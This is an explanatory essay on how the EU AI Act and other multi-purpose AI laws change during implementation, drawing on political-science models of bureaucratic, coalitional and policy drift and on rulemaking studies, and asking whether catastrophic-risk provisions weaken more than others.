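# How AI laws with several purposes change in implementation, and what happens to their provisions on catastrophic risk

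## What drift after enactment means and how to recognise it

Drift is a change after enactment in what a law requires or achieves in practice, while its text stays the same. AI laws leave a good deal of room for drift because legislators have written many of them in general terms and left agencies, standards bodies and expert drafters to work out what companies must do.

Many of these laws are also multi-purpose measures, meaning laws, orders or codes whose backers want different things from them. Backers who share an aim form a constituency. Industry may want commercial certainty from an AI law, while rights organisations want protection against discrimination and surveillance. Security agencies want warning of new weapons, and some people back the law mainly because they fear a catastrophe. These constituencies can all support the same text and then disagree about each decision on how to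 apply it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one such law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as part of a package meant to guarantee safety and fundamental rights and to strengthen uptake, investment and innovation in AI. The Act's catastrophe provisions address mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and other harm on a similar scale. Its rights provisions address discrimination, invasions of privacy, manipulation of individuals and other violations of fundamental rights.

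### One duty, from statute to enforcement

Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable of these models. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

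The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, decided the statutory wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. Providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. The wording does not specify how many tests to run, whether outsiders must run them, or how much remaining risk is too much.

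Delegated rules come next, and in many countries the government issues them as decrees. US agencies usually publish a proposed rule, take written comments and then issue a final rule, a process called notice and comment. In the EU, the Commission writes the rules. It uses delegated acts to amend or add non-essential elements of a law and implementing acts to ensure the law is applied uniformly, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains.

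The delegated power that matters most for Article 55 concerns who falls under its duty. Under *Article 51*, a model can enter the systemic-risk class by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, or by being designated by a Commission decision, made on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can also revise the compute threshold independently through a delegated act, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025).

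The Commission also chooses which acts to write. According to LexisNexis, an internal note from early 2026 listed enforcement and a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk.

A code of practice or a harmonised standard then gives companies an accepted way to meet the legal duty. Codes are voluntary. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models, and the Commission and the member states confirmed that it was adequate, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the law. Providers that use neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, as the explainer *Article 55* notes. Meta has declined to sign the code, as Soares reported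 in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), but any Meta model in the systemic-risk class still falls under Article 55.

Guidance is the least formal stage, in which the European Commission publishes its reading of the law. This reading does not bind the courts, but most companies will plan around it. The Commission's guidelines cover, among other things, when a firm that modifies or fine-tunes another firm's model takes on a provider's duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases.

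The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers of general-purpose models, enforces Article 55. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Office gained its enforcement powers only a year later. It can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Staffing limits how far it can use these powers. McNeil, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), counted 38 officials in the new enforcement team.

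The Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August 2026. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 55's clause on evaluation does not mention outside evaluators. A request for information shows providers what the Office is examining, but does not require them to hire outside evaluators.

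### The parts of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices in the highest tier, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. It permits high-risk systems, the next tier down, under conditions. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act places few requirements on the rest.

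High-risk systems fall into two groups, each with its own timetable. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. Providers in both groups must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

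A separate chapter sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect their models against cyberattack.

The Act divides only roughly into a high-risk chapter about rights and a systemic-risk chapter about catastrophe. High-risk uses include safety components in critical infrastructure, whose failure could kill many people. The Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address large-scale harms that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Comparing the provisions on rights with those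 on catastrophe therefore requires classifying each duty separately, and sometimes parts of a single duty.

### Changes that are not drift

Four other things can leave a law weaker than its supporters hoped, and people often describe them in the same terms as drift.

- Dilution before the vote: in 2024 California legislators removed a proposed new oversight agency from SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI models, before they passed it.
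- Formal amendment: on 16 June 2026 Parliament voted for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that rewrites parts of the AI Act, in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).
- Repeal: in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- A gap from the start: the Act has never covered models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out.

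The Omnibus is the case most likely to be confused with drift, because it changed the Act while implementation was under way. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for the Annex I products, according to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It did not roll back anything already in force, and it added new prohibitions. Legislators made these changes in an open vote, so a critic of the delay can say who voted for it, whereas drift is usually harder to trace to anyone.

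Delegated acts are a borderline case between amendment and implementation. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold, it would change a number in the law without the legislature passing a new one. This counts as implementation, because the Commission would be using a power the statute already contains. An amendment can also widen that power. The Omnibus text on artificialintelligenceact.eu provides for delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that may limit some high-risk duties for products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. Parliament and Council wrote that condition, and the Commission will decide how far it allows the duties to be limited.

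### Bureaucratic, coalitional and policy drift

Political scientists use "drift" for three different processes. Bureaucratic drift happens when an agency has different goals from the coalition that enacted the law and implements the law to suit its own. For example, an AI Office might accept thin evaluation reports because it cared more about good relations with providers than about the rigour of their testing. Politicians can also start this drift. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) argued in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that the legislators and the president who struck the original bargain each have an incentive to press the agency for policies that depart from it.

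Coalitional drift happens when a change of government or majority puts an agency under people whose aims differ from those of the lawmakers who passed the act. It can happen even if the agency is perfectly obedient. In *A Race for the Regs*, MacDonald and McGrath describe the dilemma this creates for US lawmakers. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its legislators have less reason to fear that the president will steer an agency away from their intentions, so broad delegation looks safe. But unified government eventually ends, and the broad powers then pass to whoever governs next.

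Policy drift, a concept developed by the Yale political scientist Jacob Hacker, occurs when a rule stays the same but its effects change because the world around it changes. For example, a minimum wage that isn't linked to inflation loses value as prices rise, even though no legislator has voted to cut it. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) reserves the word "drift" for cases where neither the formal rules nor their interpretation change. It uses "conversion" for cases where implementers reinterpret an ambiguous rule to serve new purposes, and "layering" for cases where policymakers add a new policy on top of an old one. Much of what other scholars call bureaucratic drift would be conversion in these terms. The wider definition at the start of this section covers both drift and conversion, because it includes changes in what a measure achieves as well as in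 what it requires.

The AI Act's compute threshold may already be a case of policy drift. The figure dates from 2023. In April 2026, tens of models looked likely to pass it in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold is fixed but reaches more companies every year, so the drift widens the duty. Drift also expanded two of the four American policies that Galvin and Hacker study (welfare and disability insurance), while it contracted the other two (labour law and health care).

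To tell the three apart, we need to know who acted and on whose instructions, and the evidence is often poor. France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. If the Commission gave way, the pressure would have come from governments that sat in the Council when it adopted the Act, which is close to what McCubbins and colleagues described. If the Commission left the number alone because other work came first, the result would be policy drift. But inaction is sometimes deliberate. Galvin and Hacker stress that those who gain from drift often work to block updates, and blocking leaves less evidence than a vote.

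### A five-step scale for outcomes

To compare provisions across laws one needs a common measure of what became of each. The scale here has five steps:

1. Strengthened. Implementers ask for more than the enacted text does, or apply it to more companies.
2. Kept and made operative. Someone has spelled out what compliance consists of, the start date has passed, and an authority can check and impose penalties.
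3. Kept but made conditional or optional. The duty survives, but it now depends on a trigger, an exemption or the company's own judgement.
4. Kept on paper without being applied. The text remains, but the start date has moved, a necessary rule or standard is missing, or nobody enforces it.
5. Dropped. The provision no longer binds anyone.

The baseline for measuring drift is the enacted text, not what a constituency hoped it would come to mean. Where experts write a code in several drafts, an earlier draft can serve as a second baseline. Changes from each baseline need separate grades, because a commitment can shrink from one draft to the next and still go beyond the statute.

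A grade also needs a date, because it can change. Article 55 failed part of the test for step two until August 2026, because no authority could fine a provider for breaking it. The Annex III duties, which should have begun to apply that same month, are now at step four because of formal amendment, not drift. The scale records only where a provision ended up, so how it got there needs a separate note. Reaching step two also doesn't mean that a duty works. The first requests for information are good evidence that the AI Office is using its powers, but little evidence of whether models have become safer.

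### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis has two parts: during implementation, a multi-purpose measure moves toward the goals of its strongest constituency, and its catastrophe provisions fare worse than its other provisions. One part can be true without the other. Where security agencies are the strongest constituency, for example, a measure could move firmly toward their goals while its provisions on weapons and cyberattacks did very well. Anyone testing the hypothesis has to judge each constituency's strength before looking at the result, by its money, staff, access to officials or formal powers, because defining the strongest constituency as whichever one won would make the first part true by definition.

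Showing that catastrophe provisions weakened is not enough to establish the second part, which compares them with the law's other provisions. Suppose a law has four catastrophe provisions and eight others, and three of the four weaken. If six of the other eight also weaken, the rate is 75 per cent in both groups, and the weakening was not specific to catastrophe provisions. If only two of the eight weaken, the rates are 75 and 25 per cent, and the difference needs explaining. Comparing provisions within one law also rules out some rival explanations, such as a hostile new government or a staff shortage, because these usually affect the whole law.

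Even this comparison can mislead, since catastrophe provisions are often expensive to comply with. Evaluating a frontier model for dangerous capabilities costs far more than labelling a chatbot, so if the evaluation duty weakens and the labelling duty doesn't, cost may be the whole reason. The first rival hypothesis is therefore that all demanding provisions weaken alike, whatever their purpose. If so, an expensive rights duty, such as checking a hiring system for discrimination, should weaken about as much as an expensive catastrophe duty in the same law. A fair test would compare catastrophe duties with other duties that are similarly expensive.

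The other rival explanation predicts that catastrophe provisions survive better than others. They tend to bind a small number of very large companies, security agencies have their own reasons to defend them, and a serious incident can quickly renew support for them. The AI Act's timetable fits both this explanation and the one based on cost. The systemic-risk duties became enforceable in the same summer that the legislature postponed the high-risk duties, but the high-risk duties fall on far more firms and may have been the heavier burden overall. Telling the two explanations apart would require a pair of duties in the same law that are equally costly to the companies that bear them, only one of which is about catastrophe.

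## Why broad agreement leaves implementers room to choose

A bill that needs votes from several constituencies is easier to pass when its wording is vague. For example, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art". A company can support that wording because it believes in-house testing will satisfy it, while a campaigner who worries about catastrophe can support it because she expects it to bring in outside auditors. Clearer wording might have lost the bill one of these supporters. Whoever later decides what counts as an adequate evaluation will disappoint one of them.

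Legislators also have reasons to be vague that have nothing to do with disagreement. They are short of time and technical knowledge, and nobody in 2023 could have specified tests for models that did not exist yet. Blame matters too. McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law*, recounts an argument by the political scientist Morris Fiorina: detailed rules are sure to antagonise somebody, so members of Congress take the credit for a law and let the agency take the blame for its details. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, who wrote *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*.)

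### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) gave that name to agreements in which the parties to a legal controversy accept a result, and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any deep principle. Two judges might both find a dismissal unlawful, one because she cares about the worker's dignity and the other because he cares about efficient labour markets. When the parties disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thought this practice made societies more stable and let people who disagree show each other respect. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion.

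An agreement of this kind can leave implementers with very little to decide. If rights groups and people worried about catastrophe both want companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, they can put that deadline in the bill without discussing their reasons. Agreement on abstract words leaves implementers much more to decide. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguished agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular doctrines and practices. He considered the abstract kind crucial to making a constitution and the particular kind crucial to life under an existing one. Parts of the AI Act resemble a constitution in this respect, since its definition of systemic risk covers every constituency's concern but does not rank them.

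Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using such agreements deliberately in AI policy. They wrote a few months before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, when researchers seemed to have split into two camps, one concerned with near-term harms from AI and the other with long-term risks from much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas thought the two camps exaggerated their differences and could often support the same policy. For example, limits on opaque systems that control what people see should appeal both to someone worried about surveillance by technology companies and to someone worried that one generation might use technology to lock in its values for ever. They saw similar room for agreement on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

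Stix and Maas expected joint proposals to reduce public confusion and give policymakers a single set of demands. They also conceded that parties who skip over their disagreements do not know where their agreement ends, so it may break down suddenly when a new question comes up. They called such an agreement a "stopgap", best suited to cases where action is urgent and deeper agreement looks distant. They added that settling on one policy too early may cut short a discussion that would have led both parties to prefer another.

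The last concession Stix and Maas made matters most for implementation. A careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as responsible AI development, when the parties needed a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They considered this the worst of both worlds, because the parties stop debating their principles without gaining a usable policy. They proposed tying every agreement to concrete and actionable goals.

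*Bridging the Gap* is a proposal and did not study how enacted laws fared. Its remedy is also hard to follow in a legislature, where each concrete term may lose votes. When legislators avoid a question by passing the vague version, an official or a committee has to answer it during implementation.

### How far an agency can move

McCubbins and colleagues explained why, in practice, the legislature often cannot pass a new law to correct an agency that answers the question badly. Their spatial model places policies on a line and assumes that everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own favourite point. In the example below, the line runs from 0 to 10 and measures the weight a law gives to its catastrophe provisions.

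1. One chamber of the legislature prefers 3 and the other prefers 7, and both must consent to any law. Without a law the weight is 0. The chamber at 3 will therefore accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. The chamber at 7 would accept any point in that range over having no law. They settle on 5.
2. An agency that wants 1 takes over the implementation. If it went all the way to 1, both chambers would prefer a correction to 3, and they would pass one.
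3. The agency therefore stops at 3. The chamber at 3 now has exactly what it wanted in the first place, and it blocks any correction. The chamber at 7 is four points from its goal, where the enacted compromise had left it only two points away, but it cannot legislate alone.
4. An agency that wants 9 reasons the same way in the other direction. It settles at 7, and the chamber at 7 protects it.

The agency's room for choice equals the distance between the chambers' positions, which is four points here. If both chambers had wanted 5, the agency would have had no room. A broad coalition therefore gives implementers discretion both because its members agree on vague words and because they cannot agree afterwards on how to correct the agency's reading of them.

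An election can change the result without changing the statute. Suppose the chambers move to 1 and 4. The agency that wants 1 can now have it, because the chamber at 1 will block any correction. The fall from 5 to 3 was bureaucratic drift. The further fall from 3 to 1 is coalitional drift, which happens even though the agency's aims have stayed the same. Even an agency loyal to the original 5 would have to move to 4, because both new chambers prefer 4 to 5.

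| The chambers prefer | An agency that wants 1 gets | An agency that wants 5 gets | An agency that wants 9 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 and 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The bottom row shows an election that favours the catastrophe provisions. With the chambers at 6 and 9, even an agency that wants to ignore these provisions must give them a weight of 6.

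An agency can gain room to choose when there are more "veto gates", McNollgast's term for any person or group with the power to block a policy or delay it significantly. In the original example, a president at 8 who could veto bills would widen the range from 3–7 to 3–8, while a president at 4 would not change it. The United States has an unusually large number of veto gates, including the committees of both chambers, the House leadership and the president. The United Kingdom has few, so other things being equal, a British government should find it easier to correct a wayward regulator.

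In the EU, the Commission, which includes the AI Office, implements the Act and is also the only body that can formally propose most legislation. Suppose Parliament and the Council stand at 3 and 7 and the Commission wants 1. It could implement the Act at 1 and then decline to propose a correction. Parliament can request a proposal or, in an extreme case, dismiss the whole Commission, and the EU's courts can rule that it has misapplied the Act. Even with these limits, the Commission has more room to choose than a US agency would have if it faced two chambers with the same positions.

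The model is probably wrong to treat an agency that wants 1 and an agency that wants 9 as mirror images. According to McNollgast, an agency can slow a programme down or leave part of its budget unspent, but it is unlikely to succeed with policies that its statute does not support. An agency that wants less can simply do less, while one that wants more has to impose duties on companies, which can take it to court. The model also assumes that the legislature can correct an agency effortlessly. But floor time is scarce, and both chambers might prefer 3 to 2 but not enough to pass a new bill. These two points suggest that provisions will weaken more often than they strengthen. They apply equally to rights provisions, though, so they do not show that catastrophe provisions will do worse.

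The political scientist Terry Moe objects more broadly, in *Power and Political Institutions*, that rational choice theory tends to treat institutions as voluntary cooperation that benefits everyone involved, when they are often good for some people and bad for others. In the example, the two chambers compromised on 5 without needing anyone else's consent. A constituency concerned about catastrophe might supply the experts and public pressure that get a bill passed, but still control no veto gate afterwards. The provisions it wanted would then depend on a gatekeeper who happened to share its aims.

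### Protecting an agency from later majorities

The members of an enacting coalition can foresee much of this and may try to protect their bargain by making the agency independent, for instance with fixed terms for its leaders or its own source of income. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out the drawback in a 1989 commentary, published in the *Virginia Law Review* alongside the article by McCubbins and colleagues. Independence reduces the risk of coalitional drift by protecting the agency from later majorities, but it increases the risk of bureaucratic drift because the agency is harder to correct when it strays.

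The earlier numbers show how a coalition might weigh the two dangers. Suppose its loss is the distance between the outcome and 5. Let *p* be the chance that the chambers later move from 3 and 7 to 1 and 4, and let *q* be the chance that the agency turns out to want 1 when the coalition expected it to want 5. Assume the two events are independent.

If the legislature keeps control of the agency, the coalition loses:

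- nothing if neither event happens;
- 1 point if only the chambers move, because a loyal agency retreats to 4;
- 2 points if only the agency strays, because it stops at 3;
- 4 points if both happen, because the outcome is 1.

The expected loss is *p* + 2*q* + *pq*. A fully insulated agency stays at 5 if it is loyal and goes to 1 if it is not, whatever the chambers want, so the expected loss is 4*q*. Insulation is better when *q* is smaller than *p*/(2 − *p*). If the chance of a hostile shift in the legislature is one in two, the coalition should insulate the agency as long as the chance that the agency is disloyal is below one in three. If the chance of a hostile shift is one in five, the chance of disloyalty has to be below one in nine.

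These figures are only illustrative, but they show a difficulty with catastrophe provisions in particular. The harm they address may lie many years away, and a change of majority in that time is close to certain, which favours insulation. But an agency's staff and leaders also turn over in that time, so the agency itself also becomes more likely to stray.

Other scholars have questioned whether the trade-off is this strict. Jonathan Macey argued that careful design of an agency can reduce both kinds of drift at once. A later section covers designs that might achieve this, including procedural safeguards. In *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Stephenson (2008) argued that moderate insulation can even bring policy closer to what the majority of voters wants, because an elected politician almost always deviates from the majority in one direction or the other.

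Suppose, for example, that most voters want policy set at 5, and they elect presidents who alternate between 2 and 8. The presidents' average position matches the voters', but each president is 3 points away from it. If the agency's staff want 9, and moderate insulation produces outcomes halfway between the president's position and theirs, the outcomes are 5.5 and 8.5, an average of 2 points from what voters want. Complete insulation would put the outcome at 9, which is 4 points away. Partial insulation does better here than either extreme, even though the staff are further from the voters than any president is.

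Stephenson's argument concerns present voters, while Horn and Shepsle were concerned with the coalition that passed the law. If voters have changed their minds since then, an agency that follows them closely will depart from the bargain the coalition enacted. Whether that is a fault depends on how much authority a past majority should have.

### Ambiguity and conflict

The spatial model explains little about what happens inside an implementing body when the text is unclear. The political scientist Richard Matland addressed this in 1995 with a model that sorts policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause. He intended it to reconcile the top-down and bottom-up schools of implementation research.

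| Ambiguity | Conflict | Matland's term | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative implementation | Resources |
| Low | High | Political implementation | Power to make others comply |
| High | Low | Experimental implementation | Who takes part, and local conditions |
| High | High | Symbolic implementation | The strength of local coalitions |

Different parts of the AI Act fall into different rows. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot is fairly clear and causes little conflict, so enforcement mainly depends on whether the authorities have enough staff to check. The compute threshold is perfectly clear but contested, and the outcome depends on whether France and Germany can persuade the Commission to raise it. Testing models for loss of control would be experimental implementation if companies and officials share the aim but nobody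 yet knows the best method. If companies and officials also disagree about who should run the tests and what result should stop a release, it becomes symbolic implementation, where Matland expected the strongest local coalition to prevail.

A policy's place in Matland's model can change over time. Vague wording often hides conflict while a bill is passing, so a law with several purposes may look uncontroversial until someone drafts the guidance. Anyone applying the model should therefore measure conflict during implementation, because the size of the majority that passed the law may be a poor indicator of it.

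The American community action programme of the 1960s fits his prediction about symbolic implementation fairly well. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 required the "maximum feasible participation" of residents in local anti-poverty programmes but did not define the phrase. In Chicago, Mayor Richard Daley's organisation kept control of the programme. In Syracuse, organisers used federal money to mobilise poor residents against the city government. The outcome under the same wording depended on who was strong locally. But in 1967 Congress amended the law to let local governments take charge of the programmes, so the local winners kept their position only as long as Congress left the terms alone.

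Chicago is one well-known case, so it is only weak support for the prediction that the strongest coalition wins. If we call the mayor's side the strongest because it won, the prediction can never fail. A proper test would compare many places that apply the same ambiguous text and measure each coalition's strength before the results are known.

The high-risk duties in Annex III could supply such a test, because from December 2027 national authorities in 27 countries are due to apply the same wording to uses such as sorting job applications. Article 55 cannot, because a single office enforces it for the whole EU. If Matland was right, checks on hiring systems should be stricter where trade unions and equality bodies have money, staff and access to officials, and looser where employers have the advantage. His prediction would fail if strictness depended only on the authorities' budgets. Even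 a clear success would mainly concern rights provisions, and might not apply to catastrophe provisions enforced centrally.

### Control of the agency and the case for discretion

These theories all imply that implementation moves toward the aims of whoever controls the implementing body, within limits that the gatekeepers set. The controlling group need not be the largest, or the one that did most to pass the law. A small constituency can prevail if its members write the guidance or choose the head of the agency, while a large constituency with no say over appointments may have less influence on the agency than its share of the vote would suggest. In the United States, the president fills the top posts, subject to Senate confirmation. The Senate rarely rejects a nominee, but McNollgast notes that this may be because presidents choose people the Senate will accept.

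The theories do not predict which policies a particular agency will favor. An agency that recruits from the companies it regulates might give catastrophe provisions little weight, while one that recruits safety researchers might go beyond what the legislature intended. The spatial model also does not explain how an agency with several duties divides its effort among them, because it treats the agency as one decision-maker with one goal.

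The model also leaves out the possibility that discretion improves a law for everyone. On a single line between 3 and 7, every gain for one chamber is a loss for the other. But the original text may be poor, and if an agency finds a test that costs companies less and detects dangerous behaviour more often, both chambers benefit. Precise details written into the law can also become outdated, as the AI Act's compute threshold quickly did. A statute that fixed the evaluation methods of 2023 would probably have aged just as badly.

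McNollgast traces this defence of discretion to the Progressives and their New Deal successors, who favoured broad mandates for civil servants hired on merit. James Landis, writing in 1938, saw administration as his generation's answer to the inadequacy of courts and legislatures. Jerry Mashaw later defended discretion more cautiously, accepting that delegation sometimes fails. He blamed these failures either on mistakes in an agency's design or on politicians' quiet, day-to-day interference on behalf of unhappy supporters. He thought legislators should give agencies broad mandates and make their own oversight rare and visible. Public Choice scholars, who apply economic reasoning to politics, reply that special interests will capture an agency with broad powers, and that the safest course is to delegate less.

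The objection is strongest where experts make the decisions. In McNollgast's account of the Space Shuttle, which draws on a study by Jeffrey Banks, they did not. Once development was under way, spending on the shuttle created a growing constituency of contractors and supporters of human spaceflight. They wanted an early first launch, and Congress pressed NASA for one despite the misgivings of the people running the programme. NASA's managers had the expertise that defenders of discretion rely on, but they did not control the schedule, and NASA declared the shuttle operational while they considered it unsafe and economically unsound.

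## Who takes part in rulemaking and how much it changes the rules

Most constituencies do not control the agency that implements a law, so they have to persuade it. In the United States, their main formal opportunity is notice and comment, in which anyone can comment on a proposed rule. Because this process leaves a written record, political scientists know more about it than about most other lobbying. Their main studies show which kinds of participant tend to get what they ask for, though none of these studies concerns AI.

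### The route from statute to rule

Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist who used to review draft rules at the White House budget office, describes the US procedure in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), a podcast. It has five steps:

1. An agency decides that it needs a rule, either because Congress has ordered one or because its own staff have noticed a problem, and drafts a proposal.
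2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the budget office, reviews some of these proposals.
3. The agency publishes the proposal and takes written comments. It may also hold hearings.
4. The agency reads the comments and writes the final rule. It can reject any of them, but it must respond to them and explain its choices.
5. OIRA may review the rule again before the agency publishes it. The rule then has the force of law.

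Lobbyists can try to influence every step. In the first step, they can talk to staff before the agency has published a text to defend. OIRA also meets outside groups while it reviews a rule. Written comments matter partly because courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection to it.

In the EU, the Commission usually consults the public before it proposes a law. When it later drafts delegated or implementing acts, it normally publishes them for four weeks of feedback and discusses them with experts from the member states. A committee of member states votes on most implementing acts. Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act but cannot amend it. The Commission summarises the feedback but has no general duty to answer each serious objection, so a company whose objection it ignored has weaker grounds for a legal challenge than it would in the United States.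 Codes of practice and technical standards have their own procedures, which involve some groups more directly in the drafting.

### Before the proposal

Agencies often settle the main questions before they publish a proposed rule. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied this period for the Volcker Rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that restricts banks from trading on their own account. The period ran from the Act's passage to the regulators' first proposal in October 2011. The regulators asked for public comments at the start and received more than 8,000 letters, the great majority of them copies of a form letter that supported a strict rule.

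Krawiec compared the letters with the agencies' published meeting logs. Banks, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for roughly 78 per cent of the meetings, and public interest groups, unions, researchers and other outsiders for about 12 per cent. The letters alone would have given the impression that supporters of a strict rule dominated the process.

The meeting logs show who had access to the regulators, but not what the regulators did with what they heard. The banks did not get everything they wanted. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office that the bank had described as hedging. The loss weakened an argument that the industry had made in many private meetings, and the final rule of 2013 no longer let banks justify such trades as a hedge for their whole portfolio.

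Agencies also decide how much access to give outsiders. In *Bending the Rules*, Potter studied federal rulemaking between 1995 and 2014 and argued that agencies use procedure to protect policies they care about. They consult more when they expect helpful answers, and they delay publication until the political climate improves. When interest groups are watching closely and a court challenge is likely, they also write longer and less readable proposals, because a long technical document takes more time and expertise to attack.

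Potter followed one case in detail, a Food and Drug Administration rule that made restaurants print calorie counts on their menus. The rule took about six years, and the pizza industry fought it. Potter used the case to show that an agency's procedural choices affect the content of a rule as well as its timing. Her work suggests that agencies do more than respond to lobbyists. An agency that wants strong provisions on catastrophic risk could use its procedural choices to protect them.

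### What written comments change

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether agencies favour companies. They examined more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. For each rule, they recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule had moved in that direction. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not others. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, while public interest groups sent about 6 per cent. Most of the rules attracted little public attention, and one would expect companies to have the most influence over such rules. The study recorded the direction of each change but not its size, so a small concession counted the same as a large one.

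*Inequality in Administrative Democracy* (2021), by Daniel Carpenter and seven co-authors, examined comments on financial rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. It found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more successful in changing the rules. It linked part of that success to the legal and technical sophistication of their comments. If this is right, money matters in rulemaking partly because it pays for lawyers and analysts.

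Maraam Dwidar studied whether it helps interest groups to comment together with groups unlike themselves. She told the Niskanen Center that her study covered about 350 rules that some 90 federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. She began with a sample of interest groups and traced the rules they had commented on in coalitions. She then used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both a coalition's comment and the final rule, assuming that agencies often copy wording they accept.

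Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, shared significantly more language with final rules. Dwidar called the effects "really striking" in the interview but gave no figures. Coalitions did no better if they spanned the two political parties, included businesses or had more resources. She thinks that diverse coalitions supply better information and that an agency sees their agreement as a sign of credibility. Coalitions also had more influence on rules that attracted less attention.

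A comment can share words with a final rule because both quote the proposal. To check, Dwidar removed the quotations by hand from about 225 comments, one year's worth, and measured them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so quotation did not explain the result. Her method still misses some kinds of influence, such as when a coalition persuades an agency to delete a clause, because a deletion leaves no words to match. Longer comments also matched more text, perhaps only because they contained more text to match.

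Dwidar's result on resources does not necessarily contradict Carpenter's on wealth, because the two studies compare different things. Businesses and rich groups seldom joined the coalitions that Dwidar studied, because they tend to lobby alone. Her study therefore provides little evidence about a bank that sends its own 80-page comment. Her finding is more useful to small constituencies. An organisation worried about catastrophe, for example, would probably do better to write a comment with an insurer or a trade union than with another organisation like itself.

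### Why mass letters change little

Most comments in the Volcker proceeding were form letters because copying one takes almost no effort. But 8,000 copies of a letter contain only one argument, which an agency can answer in one paragraph. Under US law, agencies have to show that the rule fits the statute and that they considered the evidence, but they don't have to treat comments as votes. A letter urging them to be tough on banks does not help them define a hedge, while a bank's lawyers can propose a definition and explain what would go wrong with the alternatives.

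Headcounts are also easy to fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced 8.5 million supporting repeal, and one college student had produced 7.7 million opposing it. The agency repealed the rules, as its majority had intended from the start.

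Mass letters can still have an effect outside the agency by showing members of Congress that voters care about a subject. A worried legislator can then put pressure on the agency's leaders or its budget. Comparing comments with final rules would not reveal that effect.

### Agreement and influence

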